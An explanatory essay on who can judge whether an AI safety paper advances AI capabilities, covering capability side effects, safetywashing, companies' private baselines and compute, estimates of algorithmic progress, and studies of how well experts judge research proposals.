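# Who Can Judge Whether an AI Safety Paper Advances AI Capabilities

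## What is being judged and what a judge needs

AI safety research aims to make AI systems more honest, more reliable and easier to control. Some of it also improves their general capabilities, such as reasoning, coding and planning. Someone has to estimate how much a given paper adds to those capabilities, and the possible judges differ in what they know and what they stand to gain.

In an invented example, two university researchers and an engineer at an AI company develop a training method that makes a language model assert fewer falsehoods. On a test of truthfulness, the share of false answers falls from 30% to 18%. The model's average score on general tests of reasoning and coding also rises, from 61 to 64. The authors regard this three-point gain as a harmless by-product. The foundation that paid for the work approved a proposal about honesty that did not mention reasoning scores. The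 company reviewer who must clear the paper for release knows that colleagues have used a similar trick for a year, but is not allowed to tell outsiders. A conference reviewer suspects that the authors tuned the original model badly and that the gain would disappear if they compared their results with a better-tuned one.

All four could be right, because each has a different question in mind.

### Capability side effects and the safety-capabilities balance

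A capability side effect, also called a "capabilities externality", is an increase in AI systems' general capabilities caused by research aimed at safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, explain the term by comparing three models. A researcher who starts with model A and wants a better score on some safety metric can build model B, which beats A on that metric but has the same general capabilities, or model C, which beats A on both. The rise in general capabilities from A to C is the externality. Hendrycks and Mazeika do not call it bad in itself. A more intelligent model can avoid more accidents but can also do more damage, so C's overall effect on safety is harder to judge than B's.

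The invented method produces a model C. Truthfulness is one area where Hendrycks and Mazeika expect this. They divide truthfulness into accuracy, calibration (confidence that matches how often the model is right) and honesty (asserting only what the model holds to be true). Greater accuracy is a gain in general capabilities, so they advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty. A judge of the invented paper would want to know which of the three the method changed.

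The safety-capabilities balance is how much a result improves safety compared with how much it improves general capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika loosely call this a ratio, but a 12-point drop in falsehoods and a three-point gain on reasoning tests have no common unit. Their comparison with ordinary progress is easier to use. More accurate image classifiers also tend to be better at flagging unusual inputs. A method that raises both scores along that trend makes the model no safer than ordinary progress would have, while one that raises the flagging score above the trend improves the balance. For the invented method, a judge would check whether models that score 64 on general tests usually give about 18% false answers anyway.

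Advancing capabilities and enabling misuse are separate problems, and a paper can pose either one without the other. For example, an alignment technique can make a model more obedient to a criminal without making it more capable. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) recommends that technical alignment papers include a short assessment of the risk of misuse.

In November 2026, two proposals to slow frontier AI by limiting the computing power that companies spend on it made the definition of capabilities work a practical question. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, count any use of computing power as capabilities work if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even when it also helps safety. They concede that a crisp definition is hard to give and that there are many edge cases. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for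 the purpose of pacing?*, would rather mislabel harmless work as capabilities work than miss real capabilities work. Both rules are stricter than a test that weighs safety gains against capabilities gains. The invented method would probably count as capabilities work under either rule, however much it improved honesty.

### Four questions in one judgment

The judgment breaks down into four questions:

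1. Does the method raise general capabilities when someone measures it?
2. Is it new to the leading developers?
3. Would it still work at full scale, and would developers adopt it?
4. How soon would others have found it anyway?

**Measured effect.** Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend measuring a method's effect on both its safety metric and scores that track general capabilities. Verbal argument is a poor substitute for these measurements. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) collected plausible arguments for and against treating various topics as safety research, then checked how closely the usual safety tests track capability. They gave 26 chat models a dozen general tests and standardised the scores into a table B, with a row for each model and a column for each test. They then found the direction PC₁ along which the models differed most, accounting for about 71% of the variation.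 The capabilities score of model *i* is its position along that direction, (B · PC₁)ᵢ. They correlated the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety test.

TruthfulQA, a widely used test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, had a correlation of 81.2%. That is close to the 81.5% Ren and colleagues cite between the mathematics parts of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams built to measure much the same thing. On a test of sycophancy, the habit of repeating a user's preferred answer, the correlation was −66.8%, meaning that more capable models tended to do worse. For calibration, one common error measure had a correlation of 20.1% with accuracy, while another, the Brier score, had 95.5%, so the value of advice to work on calibration depends on which metric a researcher picks.

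These figures describe tests, but a judge has to assess a method. Although a high correlation across models makes a truthfulness gain suspect, someone still has to train the same model with and without the method, and run the general tests on both, to determine whether the method raised capabilities.

The suggested general tests are also out of date. In 2022 Hendrycks and Mazeika suggested scores on Atari games and on ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) offers a more current measure, a statistical method that places models and tests on a single scale even when the models have not all taken the same tests. Another candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend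 on the later stage of reinforcement learning, so it would not reflect the invented method at all if the method were applied there. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure has equal steps, as the Celsius scale does. An increase from 61 to 64 may therefore be a large improvement or a trivial one.

**Novelty.** The invented paper reports a gain over the model it started from, but it advances the frontier only if it improves on frontier practice, meaning the methods that the leading developers use now, published or not. Research on optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training, shows that the two gains can differ greatly. Inventors of new optimizers commonly reported training 1.4 to 2 times as fast as with AdamW, long the standard. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW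 with ten alternatives and found that much of the reported advantage came from weak baselines. Correcting a single setting in a widely copied AdamW recipe made a small model train up to twice as fast, and no alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as a properly tuned AdamW.

The gains from different methods can also overlap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured how much various known improvements reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. Multiplying the gains measured separately predicted a 21.7-fold saving, but the improvements together gave a 7.9-fold saving. How much a method helps a developer therefore depends on which methods the developer already uses, and outsiders can seldom see this.

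**Scale and adoption.** Academic experiments usually involve models far smaller than commercial ones, and an effect can shrink as models get larger. Wen and colleagues found that the best optimizers were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion, still a small size commercially. They also noted that developers had not widely adopted the new optimizers, with the notable exception of the Chinese model Kimi K2.

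An effect can also grow with scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with made-up numbers for a method that saves a factor of 1.1 in a small training run and a factor of 4 in one 100,000 times larger. Gundlach and colleagues measured a real case, the change from LSTMs, an older type of network, to the transformers that underlie today's language models. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient at reaching a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at reaching a better one. They tested models of under 30 million parameters, and their figure of about 77-fold for 2017 training budgets is an extrapolation. Still, a small experiment that finds no side effect does not rule one out at a larger scale.

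**Acceleration.** If a method works, is new and scales, its effect on the frontier is how much earlier a capability arrives because someone wrote the paper. Many safety researchers have assumed that the difference is negligible. *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research*, a project proposal from the days of OpenAI's GPT-2, gives what its author considers the best argument for that view: someone else will probably do the same work, likely within six months. The author had dropped several ambitious capabilities projects and each time saw another group carry out the work soon afterwards. This is one person's recollection, and ideas that nobody took up are easy to forget. The author mostly agreed with the argument but knew of no one who had tested it thoroughly.

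The judgment also depends on the unit used to measure a paper's effect. The online discussion *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's preferences between its answers. One participant called replaceability "a huge correction term" and preferred to ask how much investment the work had moved forward, and by how long, instead of crediting the work with all of that investment.

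The four answers depend on one another. Publishing a method that the leading developers already use cannot speed them up, but it may help developers who are further behind. If nobody adopts a method, even a large measured gain matters little. A small gain can matter if it grows with scale and no one else was close to finding the method.

### The four judges and when they act

At least four parties are in a position to judge a safety paper, and they come to it at different points in its life.

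| Judge | When they act | What they have in hand | What they can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funder | Before the work begins | A proposal | Whether the work happens, and on what terms |
| Authors | From the first idea to publication | The code, the data and the failed runs | The experiments, the text and the choice to publish |
| Reviewer inside an AI company | When staff ask to publish | The draft and the company's own methods | Whether the paper leaves the company, and in what form |
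| Peer reviewer at a conference or journal | After submission | The manuscript | Acceptance and some of the wording |

Most papers do not go through all four. A company reviewer sees only work that the company's staff took part in, and many papers have no outside funder. Authors may also put their judgment in writing, for instance in the x-risk sheet, a questionnaire that Hendrycks and Mazeika designed for this.

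### Four tests of a judge

**Expertise** is the ability to understand the method and the evidence. The four questions require different kinds of expertise. A good experimenter can measure a side effect on a small model, but forecasting adoption requires some knowledge of how companies train large models, and estimating acceleration requires a sense of what other groups are working on.

**Information** is access to the facts, and skill cannot replace it. To tell whether a method is new to the leading developers, a judge needs records held inside a few companies. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes of pretraining results that "labs rarely share this kind of data", and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the world cannot currently see what happens inside AI labs.

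Timing determines both what a judge can know and what the judgment can achieve. A funder can stop a project before it produces anything, but has to guess its effect on capabilities before anyone has run the experiment. Ren and colleagues found it difficult to predict which safety tests would be independent of capability. Peer reviewers can see results, but by then the paper is often already online, and rejecting it does not remove it. Evidence about scale and adoption mostly arrives years after the decision to publish.

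**Interest** is what the judge stands to gain or lose from the answer, and it can push an estimate down as well as up.

### Bias in both directions

A judge has reason to understate a side effect when a paper needs to pass as safety work to win a grant, get into a safety workshop or satisfy an employer that has promised to favour such research. Ren and colleagues call presenting capability gains as safety progress "safetywashing", and they allow that it can happen without intent. The GPT-2-era proposal describes how this can happen. Its author suspected that researchers dismissed the issue partly because they wanted to carry on with their work and partly because nobody around them seemed worried. Companies would face the same temptation under a limit on capabilities research. Dean and Larsen list mislabelling such research as one way to defeat their scheme and warn that it needs no explicit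 deception, which is one reason they want an outside auditor to check the figures.

Researchers have a reason to overstate an effect, because a large one makes a paper look important. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) describes how a method often shows a big speedup in its inventors' own paper and a smaller one in a controlled comparison. Those inventors were promoting capability gains, but a safety researcher who wants attention from the wider field has a similar motive.

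Companies also have a commercial motive to withhold research. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledging that the pretraining results the company published in November 2026 gave competitors a clearer picture of its position. OpenAI published them anyway. A company less willing to inform its competitors could hold back a useful method and cite the method's capability side effects as the reason, and outsiders would have little means of checking.

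Both biases can appear in the same argument. In the RLHF discussion, a critic recalled that researchers had defended their work by saying that it might well not have happened without them, while also expecting it to have little commercial effect. Together, these beliefs make the research look both important and harmless. The researcher the critic was addressing rejected this account of his position, saying he had always thought someone else would probably have developed RLHF.

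## What AI developers know that outsiders do not

The company reviewer in the invented example knew that the paper's trick was not new to the company, because colleagues had used it for a year. To judge whether a result is new to a developer, someone has to compare it with the developer's private baseline, meaning what its unpublished methods already achieve.

### What the developers hold

| What only the developer has | Questions it helps to answer | What an outsider has instead |
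|---|---|---|
| Unpublished training methods | Is the method new to the leading developers? | Published papers, rumours |
| Failed experiments | Is the measured effect real? How soon would others have found the method? | Very little, since researchers seldom publish failures |
| Results at full scale | Would the method still work at full scale? | Small experiments and extrapolation |
| A record of which published ideas it has adopted | Would developers adopt the method, and have they done so already? | What some developers choose to report |

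A company's notes on its failed experiments can change how a reviewer judges a paper. Suppose the company once tried something like the invented truthfulness method and gave up because the gain vanished when engineers tuned the original model properly. A reviewer who had read those notes would distrust the three-point rise in reasoning scores. Suppose instead that the engineers gave up because training kept crashing, and the university researchers have now found the fix. The idea would be old, but the paper would still give the company a fix it had stopped looking for.

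Davidson sketches how a company could use its full-scale results to measure gains in efficiency. The company keeps a scaling curve that relates computing power to performance for last year's methods. After training a new model, it reads off the curve how much computing power the old methods would have needed to match it. In his made-up example, the new model took 3 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and the old methods would have needed 10²⁶, so efficiency rose about threefold. This calculation favors methods that improve with scale, so he suggests also running the new methods with last year's amount of computing power. Davidson is guessing at what companies do. Still, a company with such a curve could test a single technique in the same way, which an outsider without one could not do.

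### The gap in computing power

Outsiders lack the computing power to run the experiments themselves. Less than a decade ago, a researcher could train a language model on a handful of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation. A frontier model in 2025 required more than 100,000 GPUs and hundreds of millions of dollars of computing, according to *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article in Transformer, a publication that covers AI. Adam Gleave, founder of the safety research organisation FAR.AI, told Transformer that academic computer science "is not structured to support that".

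If one GPU sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 100,000 of them can complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about a month. A university group with eight of the same GPUs would need nearly a thousand years for that run, and about ten years for a trial a hundredth of its size.

Company budgets are still growing fast. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At the 2026 rate, it spends its 2023 total about every four days, though some of the money goes toward serving customers.

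Tadepalli (2026) points out in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that researchers without computing power cannot find out which of their ideas work. He uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute means the computing power available for research. By this formula, a university team that matched a company's staff but had a thousandth of its computing power would make between 4% and 5% as much progress. This is only a rough estimate, because the formula models AI companies.

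Wen and colleagues needed only small models to expose the weak baselines in optimizer research. Academics can therefore use small experiments to find that a reported gain isn't real, but they are much less able to tell how a real gain would change in a training run thousands of times larger.

### What companies disclose

Outsiders can also ask the companies for information. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier AI models, spent several months of 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it received, which includes figures on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power devoted to each, test scores for internal models, and interviews with staff. Someone judging safety papers would want much the same material.

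Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. When a British parliamentary committee asked why, Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied that the material was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White declined to give it to the committee and accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

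If facts about Anthropic's methods could speed up its competitors, the competitors must lack some of those methods. The redactions are therefore evidence that private baselines differ between companies, but only weak evidence, because a company protecting its revenue would give the same reason for them.

Public statements can also leave out the doubts behind them. In August 2026 Anthropic wrote in a public report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version of the report put the central estimate just under two. In that version, Anthropic described the estimate as more likely too high than too low, but also said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR, which had access to the private version, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks were low, but thought the models might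 already have crossed the company's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

### Where outsiders have misjudged the frontier

The clearest known error by outsiders concerns training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which public estimates had typically put too high. In December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He concluded that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods rather than more computing power, had dominated the recent growth in capabilities.

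In a discussion on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*), Vladimir Nesov, an outsider, revisited his estimate that the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4.x models took 3 × 10²⁶ operations. He had based it partly on the cost of running such models and Anthropic's profit margin on them. To fit the disclosure, he revised his guesses about the numerical precision of the training, the efficiency of the chips and the amount of text per parameter, and halved his estimate of the hardware. He also pointed out that the disclosure covers only "most" models, so the largest ones could have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

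Such errors also distort judgments of novelty. Outsiders can see how well a model performs, so if they overestimate the computing power behind it, they underestimate the developer's methods. If the developer needed only a third of the computing power they assumed, its methods are three times as efficient as they inferred. Outsiders who make this mistake will be too ready to believe that a published technique is new to that developer.

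Outsiders also misjudge AI progress because they cannot see unreleased models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's charts, describes three internal Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. Mowshowitz reports that including internal models raised one estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times. He also notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, whereas METR's central estimate was about 2 times. METR's range was roughly 1.3 to 3 times, so Greenblatt's forecast was low, though its upper end met the bottom of that range.

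Even accurate figures can mislead when a company publishes only some of them. Kaplan compares three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, whose pretraining losses were almost identical, at 0.902 to 0.904. They scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal version of a general capability index. Nearly all of the difference came from later reinforcement learning. An outsider who had only the loss figures would have concluded that OpenAI's methods had barely changed.

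### Estimating algorithmic progress from public data

Anson Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast methods improve without access to any company's scaling curves. They first put 179 models and 38 tests on one scale, using 1,324 published or in-house scores and the equation

score = σ(α(C − D)).

Here C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, α sets how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%.

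They then related capability to training compute F:

C = k ln F + b.

The number k is the return on extra computing power. The number b stands for the quality of the methods, because a model with a higher b reaches the same capability with less computing power. The two are hard to separate, since developers usually improve their methods and enlarge their training runs at the same time. Ho and colleagues therefore estimated k from families of models that one developer had trained with the same recipe at different sizes. Within a family b stays fixed, so the slope gives k. They had enough data on only three families, Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168.

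They then used k to calculate b for the other models and found that b rose by 0.297 a year at the frontier. The computing power needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

The sixfold figure is uncertain, with a plausible range of 1 to 50 across the three families. LLaMA 2 alone gives a central estimate of fourfold and LLaMA 3.1 gives twentyfold, and Ho and colleagues could not explain why LLaMA 3.1 differed so much. When they tracked the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models, they got about ninefold. They also assumed that methods improve equally fast at every scale because they lacked the data to test this.

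The calculation also needs a figure for each model's training compute. Overestimating every model's compute by the same factor would not affect the estimated rate of progress, because it would shift every b equally. But if outsiders overestimate compute by a larger factor for recent models than for older ones, b will seem to rise too slowly and they will underestimate progress. Kaplan's disclosure covers models released after this study, so it does not correct the sixfold figure, but anyone who extends the series into 2026 has reason to worry about this error.

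### What a 10% gain is worth

Take another invented paper, in which safety researchers describe a method that makes training 10% more efficient. A developer that adopts it gets the benefit of 1.1 times its computing power. If efficiency is already growing sixfold a year, then *n* days of ordinary progress multiply it by 6^(*n*/365). Setting that equal to 1.1 gives

*n* = 365 × ln(1.1) / ln(6) ≈ 19 days.

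The paper has this value if the method is new to the developer, the developer adopts it immediately, and the whole 10% still holds at full scale when combined with everything the developer already does.

An outsider does not know whether the first two conditions hold, so they have to multiply the 19 days by the chance that both do. Sensible people could put that chance anywhere from 10% to 90%, which gives an expected gain of 2 to 17 days. An insider may know that the company has used the method since last spring, in which case the gain is zero. If the other assumptions hold, the true gain for any one developer is either zero or 19 days, and the outsider's estimate is an average of the two, weighted by that chance.

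Other assumptions change the result by less:

| Assumption | Days gained |
|---|---|
| New, adopted at once, sixfold progress a year | 19 |
| The same, with fourfold progress (the LLaMA 2 estimate) | 25 |
| The same, with twentyfold progress (the LLaMA 3.1 estimate) | 12 |
| Sixfold progress, but the gain overlaps with existing methods | 13 |
| The developer already uses the method, or never adopts it | 0 |

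The row on overlap uses a result from Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the saving from combined methods was, on a logarithmic scale, about two thirds of what separate measurements had predicted. A new method could overlap more than this or hardly at all, depending on what the developer already does.

Between these rows, the answer varies by a factor of about two depending on the pace of progress, and by a factor of nine depending on novelty and adoption. A yes or no from the company on novelty and adoption would therefore help an outsider more than a better estimate of the yearly rate of progress.

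Nineteen days of algorithmic progress is also less than 19 days of overall AI progress, because developers keep adding computing power. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year from all causes. The 10% gain adds 0.168 × ln(1.1), or 0.016 units, which is about 11 days of progress at that rate. The lead lasts only until someone else would have found the method.

### What insiders do not know

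A reviewer at an AI company can tell whether a method is new to that company, but not whether other frontier developers already use it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, believes that his company trains models more efficiently than its peers, but IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese report of his remarks, notes that Anthropic cannot see other developers' training data. The loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published do not show whether he is right either. Kaplan explains that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

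AI companies may differ greatly in what they know. The commentator nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Anthropic's models showed a similar jump only in late 2025. He suspects that the same technique reached Anthropic about a year later. If he is right, Anthropic would have learned a great deal from a paper explaining that technique in early 2025, while OpenAI would have learned nothing, and a reviewer at either company would have misjudged the paper's effect on the other.

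METR instead attributes most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI doing research work. Tadepalli gives METR's figure as 80% but argues that the share falls below half after accounting for the extra computing power Anthropic would have bought for its faster researchers. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were also unsure. A reviewer with complete records would know which methods a company uses, but not necessarily how much each contributed.

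Not every employee sees those records. Some company researchers told the publication Transformer that they have little more access than academics do. A safety researcher at a leading company may therefore know no more than an outsider about how the company trains its largest models.

Information also leaks out. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier companies, and Transformer reports that safety researchers in the Bay Area commonly have close friends, colleagues or partners at one. Staff who change employers take with them a sense of what worked, even if they keep the details to themselves. Davidson mentions rumours of tenfold yearly efficiency gains but has to guess how the figure was calculated. A well-connected outsider can infer from such hearsay that a method is probably old, but the hearsay is hard to check or cite, and it reaches some outsiders much sooner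 than others.

Outsiders know more about open-weight developers, which let anyone download their trained models, because these developers often publish their methods too. Ho and colleagues could estimate k only because they had training-compute figures for several sizes of LLaMA, and outsiders know that Kimi K2's developer adopted a new optimizer. Once an open-weight developer has described a method, every competitor can use it, so a safety paper that repeats it is unlikely to help any of them much. If no open-weight developer has described the method, an outsider still cannot tell whether a closed company already uses it.

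## Funders as judges of proposals

Most funders are outside the leading AI developers, and they judge a paper when it is still only a proposal. They can accept or reject the proposal, redirect the work, or attach conditions to the money.

### From the call to the grant

A funder usually starts with a call for proposals, which describes the research it wants and the criteria it will apply. Researchers write their proposals to fit the call, so a criterion about capability gains influences proposals before anyone reads them. Some applicants will drop an idea that would fail it. Others will add tests of general capabilities to their planned experiments, and some will only add a reassuring paragraph. The funder's staff then read the proposals, often with help from outside experts. Successful applicants sign a grant agreement, in which the funder can specify what they must measure and report.

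The foundation in the invented example approved a proposal about honesty that did not mention reasoning scores. If its call for proposals asked only how the work would improve safety, the applicants had no reason to mention them. If the call had also required applicants to list the general tests on which they would compare the model with and without their method, the foundation would have been sure to learn that the score rose from 61 to 64, though not in advance. An outside reviewer could also have asked how the applicants planned to tune the original model. The conference reviewer had the same worry, but only after the experiments were over.

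The funder also has to decide how much a capability gain should count against a proposal. If it refused everything that Dean and Larsen count as capabilities work, it would have to reject the truthfulness project once it expected the three-point rise. It could still fund the project if it weighed that gain against the drop in falsehoods.

### Ranking proposals by their balance

In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) advise governments, international organisations and philanthropic foundations that fund alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as their developers intend. They warn of a "relative progress problem", in which a project advances capabilities more than safeguards. They say this can happen if the research yields insights that directly help capabilities work, or if it makes existing AI systems more useful, which speeds up further progress.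 It can also happen if someone deliberately diverts the project's resources to capabilities, or if the project attracts interest in building more capable systems. A reviewer who reads only the technical plan can look for insights that would help capabilities work but will probably miss the other risks.

Guest and colleagues recommend that funders favour the projects that reduce large-scale risks most relative to how much they increase AI systems' usefulness. Their main reason is that companies already have a strong incentive to make their systems useful, so public money spent on usefulness may only replace money that a company would have spent. This rule ranks projects but doesn't set a minimum score for funding. A funder with a larger budget will fund projects further down the ranking, so a large government programme could fund the truthfulness project while a small foundation rejected it,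 and both would be following the advice.

Usefulness is broader than general capabilities. A chatbot that follows its developer's instructions more faithfully is more useful to that developer, even if it can't solve any new problems. A funder that marked proposals down for making AI more useful would penalize some projects that have no capability side effect, so it would do better to ask about usefulness and capabilities separately.

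The point about replacement applies to safety benefits as well as side effects. If a company would soon have developed the truthfulness method anyway, the grant hardly accelerates either capabilities or safety. A funder can count the safety benefit in full and dismiss the side effect as inevitable only if it has reason to think that companies would have found the capability gain without the safety benefit. Sometimes it will, because a developer might well adopt a trick that raises reasoning scores and never check how the trick affects false statements.

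For each project, Guest and colleagues want funders to estimate how far it would reduce the risks of accidents and misuse, how far it might increase them, and whether anything could limit the increase. They recommend consulting outside experts and organising formal red-teaming, in which people look for ways a project could backfire. They also suggest that researchers consider sharing some findings only with groups that work on reducing AI risks, perhaps through national AI safety institutes. A funder could write such a limit into the grant agreement.

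All of this assumes that experts can read a proposal and tell good from bad.

### How far experts agree about proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how often experienced safety researchers agree about which of two proposals is better. They were building a test for AI models as part of Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship, but the human results matter at least as much to a funder.

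Baig and colleagues began with 93 real proposals from the program. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, inferred questions that might have motivated them, then wrote new proposals to answer those questions. The final set had 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions, each cut to 200–250 words. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety rated the proposals from 1 to 5, with four rating each proposal. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not been part of that discussion.

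| Judgments | Agreement with researchers outside the discussion |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least two points apart | 83% |
| The 92 pairs selected for the test | 77% |

Two people guessing at random would agree 50% of the time, so the researchers' first judgments were barely better than chance. Discussion did not raise agreement overall, only among judgments that a researcher held with strong confidence, which were fewer than a fifth of the total. The 83% comes from just 18 comparisons.

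The 77% agreement was measured on easy cases. A pair entered the test only if one researcher felt strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. Funders often have to decide on proposals close to the cut-off, which this filter removes. In the full set, 72% of scores were a 2 or a 3, so most proposals scored close together. The labels also depend heavily on two researchers, who supplied 38 and 27 of the 92. Baig and colleagues dropped some pairs to stop a handful of proposals from dominating, and when they chose which pairs to drop at random instead of by a fixed rule, agreement ranged from 70% to 82%.

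Agreement is not the same as accuracy. Suppose that one of two proposals really is better, and that each researcher picks it with probability *p*, independently of the others. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

*a* = *p*² + (1 − *p*)².

An agreement rate of 53% then implies that each researcher is right about 62% of the time, which is respectable. But with only 370 comparisons, the true agreement rate could easily be 50% or 56%, and each researcher would be right 50% or 67% of the time, respectively. The formula also fails if researchers share a mistaken belief, because that makes them agree more often without being right more often.

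The raters had 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes in discussion for every fifteen proposals, or ten minutes for each. Misreading by one researcher caused 17% of the disagreements, and a funder could remove most of those by allowing more time. The largest cause, at 23%, was different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would generalise, and more time would help less with those. Another 21% came from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently, and 9% from one researcher not knowing about earlier work.

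Someone judging capability side effects would face several of the same problems. They would need to judge how a method generalises to tell whether it still works at full scale, and to know earlier work, including companies' unpublished work, to tell whether it is new. Their task is easier in one respect, because an experiment can show whether a method raised a model's general test scores, but no experiment can settle how funders should weigh importance against tractability.

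*TASTE* does not measure how well anyone judges side effects, and its rubric has no question about capability gains. The rubric defines the top score as the level of a full-time alignment researcher's proposal, and raters were to consider what would help advanced AI turn out well. They could have marked a proposal down for its side effects on that ground, but the rubric did not prompt them to. Raters were also not supposed to penalise an idea because they knew of unpublished work on it. That is sensible for a test of AI models, which have no access to unpublished work, but a judge of novelty would need to count such work against the idea.

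A funder judging a proposal for *TASTE* itself would have had reason to consider whether the work could advance capabilities. *TASTE* aims to help automate safety research by measuring whether models can recognise good proposals. Training models to do better on such tests might also make them better at choosing research projects in general, including projects that raise capabilities. How much of the skill would carry over is uncertain, and 92 pairs are too few to be of much use in training. The technique for getting more consistent labels from experts could also help with any task that has no clear right answer, in safety or outside it. The *TASTE* rubric would not have prompted a reviewer to raise any of these points.

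### Predicting which idea will work

Researchers can avoid the agreement problem by predicting something that has a known answer. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, for example two methods of getting a model to ignore its safety training. The task was to predict from descriptions alone which idea had done better on most of the benchmarks in the paper. They trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs, combined it with a program that searched for relevant earlier papers, and tested the resulting system on 1,585 later pairs.

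Wen, Si and colleagues recruited 25 experts in language processing for a smaller comparison on 45 pairs. Five experts judged each pair, and most had published on the topic they were judging. Their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, no better than guessing. Even the most accurate experts on each topic, picked out after the fact, were right only 60% of the time. The system got 64.4% of these pairs right, and 77% of the full test set.

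The percentages make the comparison between people and machine look stronger than it is. On 45 pairs, the system got 29 right (64.4%) and the experts got 22 (48.9%), a difference of seven pairs. Wen, Si and colleagues had also chosen this subset to be challenging. The experts' result matters more to a funder. They were working in their own fields with a clear definition of success, and spent about nine minutes on each pair, but could not tell which method would work.

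The experts' votes agreed with their own majority 75.1% of the time, only a little more than chance would produce. Five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority about 69% of the time, because each vote helps to make up the majority it is compared with. Part of the experts' agreement may have come from a shared bias, since they were often misled when the more mathematically complex idea failed.

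A funder could adapt this set-up to capability side effects. It would describe the original model as one idea and the same model with the proposed method applied as the other, then ask which would score higher on general tests of reasoning and coding. The prediction would cover only the measured effect, not novelty, scale or acceleration. Wen, Si and colleagues did not try this, and their results don't directly estimate how accurate such predictions would be.

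Such a system would also inherit a fault from its training data. It would learn from published comparisons, and inventors of new methods often compare them with badly tuned rivals, as the optimizer research showed. It would therefore be good at predicting the results authors will report, which may differ from what a fair comparison would find.

### AI models as judges of research

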